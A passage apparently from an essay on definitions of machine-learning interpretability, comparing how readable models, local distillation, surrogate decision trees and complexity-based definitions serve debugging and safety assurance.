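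Readability by construction is more useful for debugging. Explanations of single decisions can give engineers hints to test, but a readable model also lets them find the faulty part and change it, for example by correcting one curve in an additive model. With local distillation, the fault may be in the teacher, where no equation would reveal it. In the apartment experiments, though, a note about the unusual layout helped people correct the model's mistake more than the visible weights did.

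Safety assurance requires knowing about decisions the model hasn't made yet, so the per-decision definition ranks last. Inference equivariance would be ideal because it covers every input, but nobody can check it case by case for a large model. A small decision tree that imitates the model is easier to study, but if it disagrees with the model on one input in ten thousand, that input could be the dangerous one. Bressan and colleagues require a good tree for every distribution of inputs, but the tree can differ from one distribution to another, and engineers may not know which distribution the model will face.

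The huge tree does better on safety than its size suggests, because a computer can search all its endpoints for a forbidden decision. The relevant property for safety is how easily a computer can answer questions about the whole model, which is closer to the complexity-based definition than to anything in the table.
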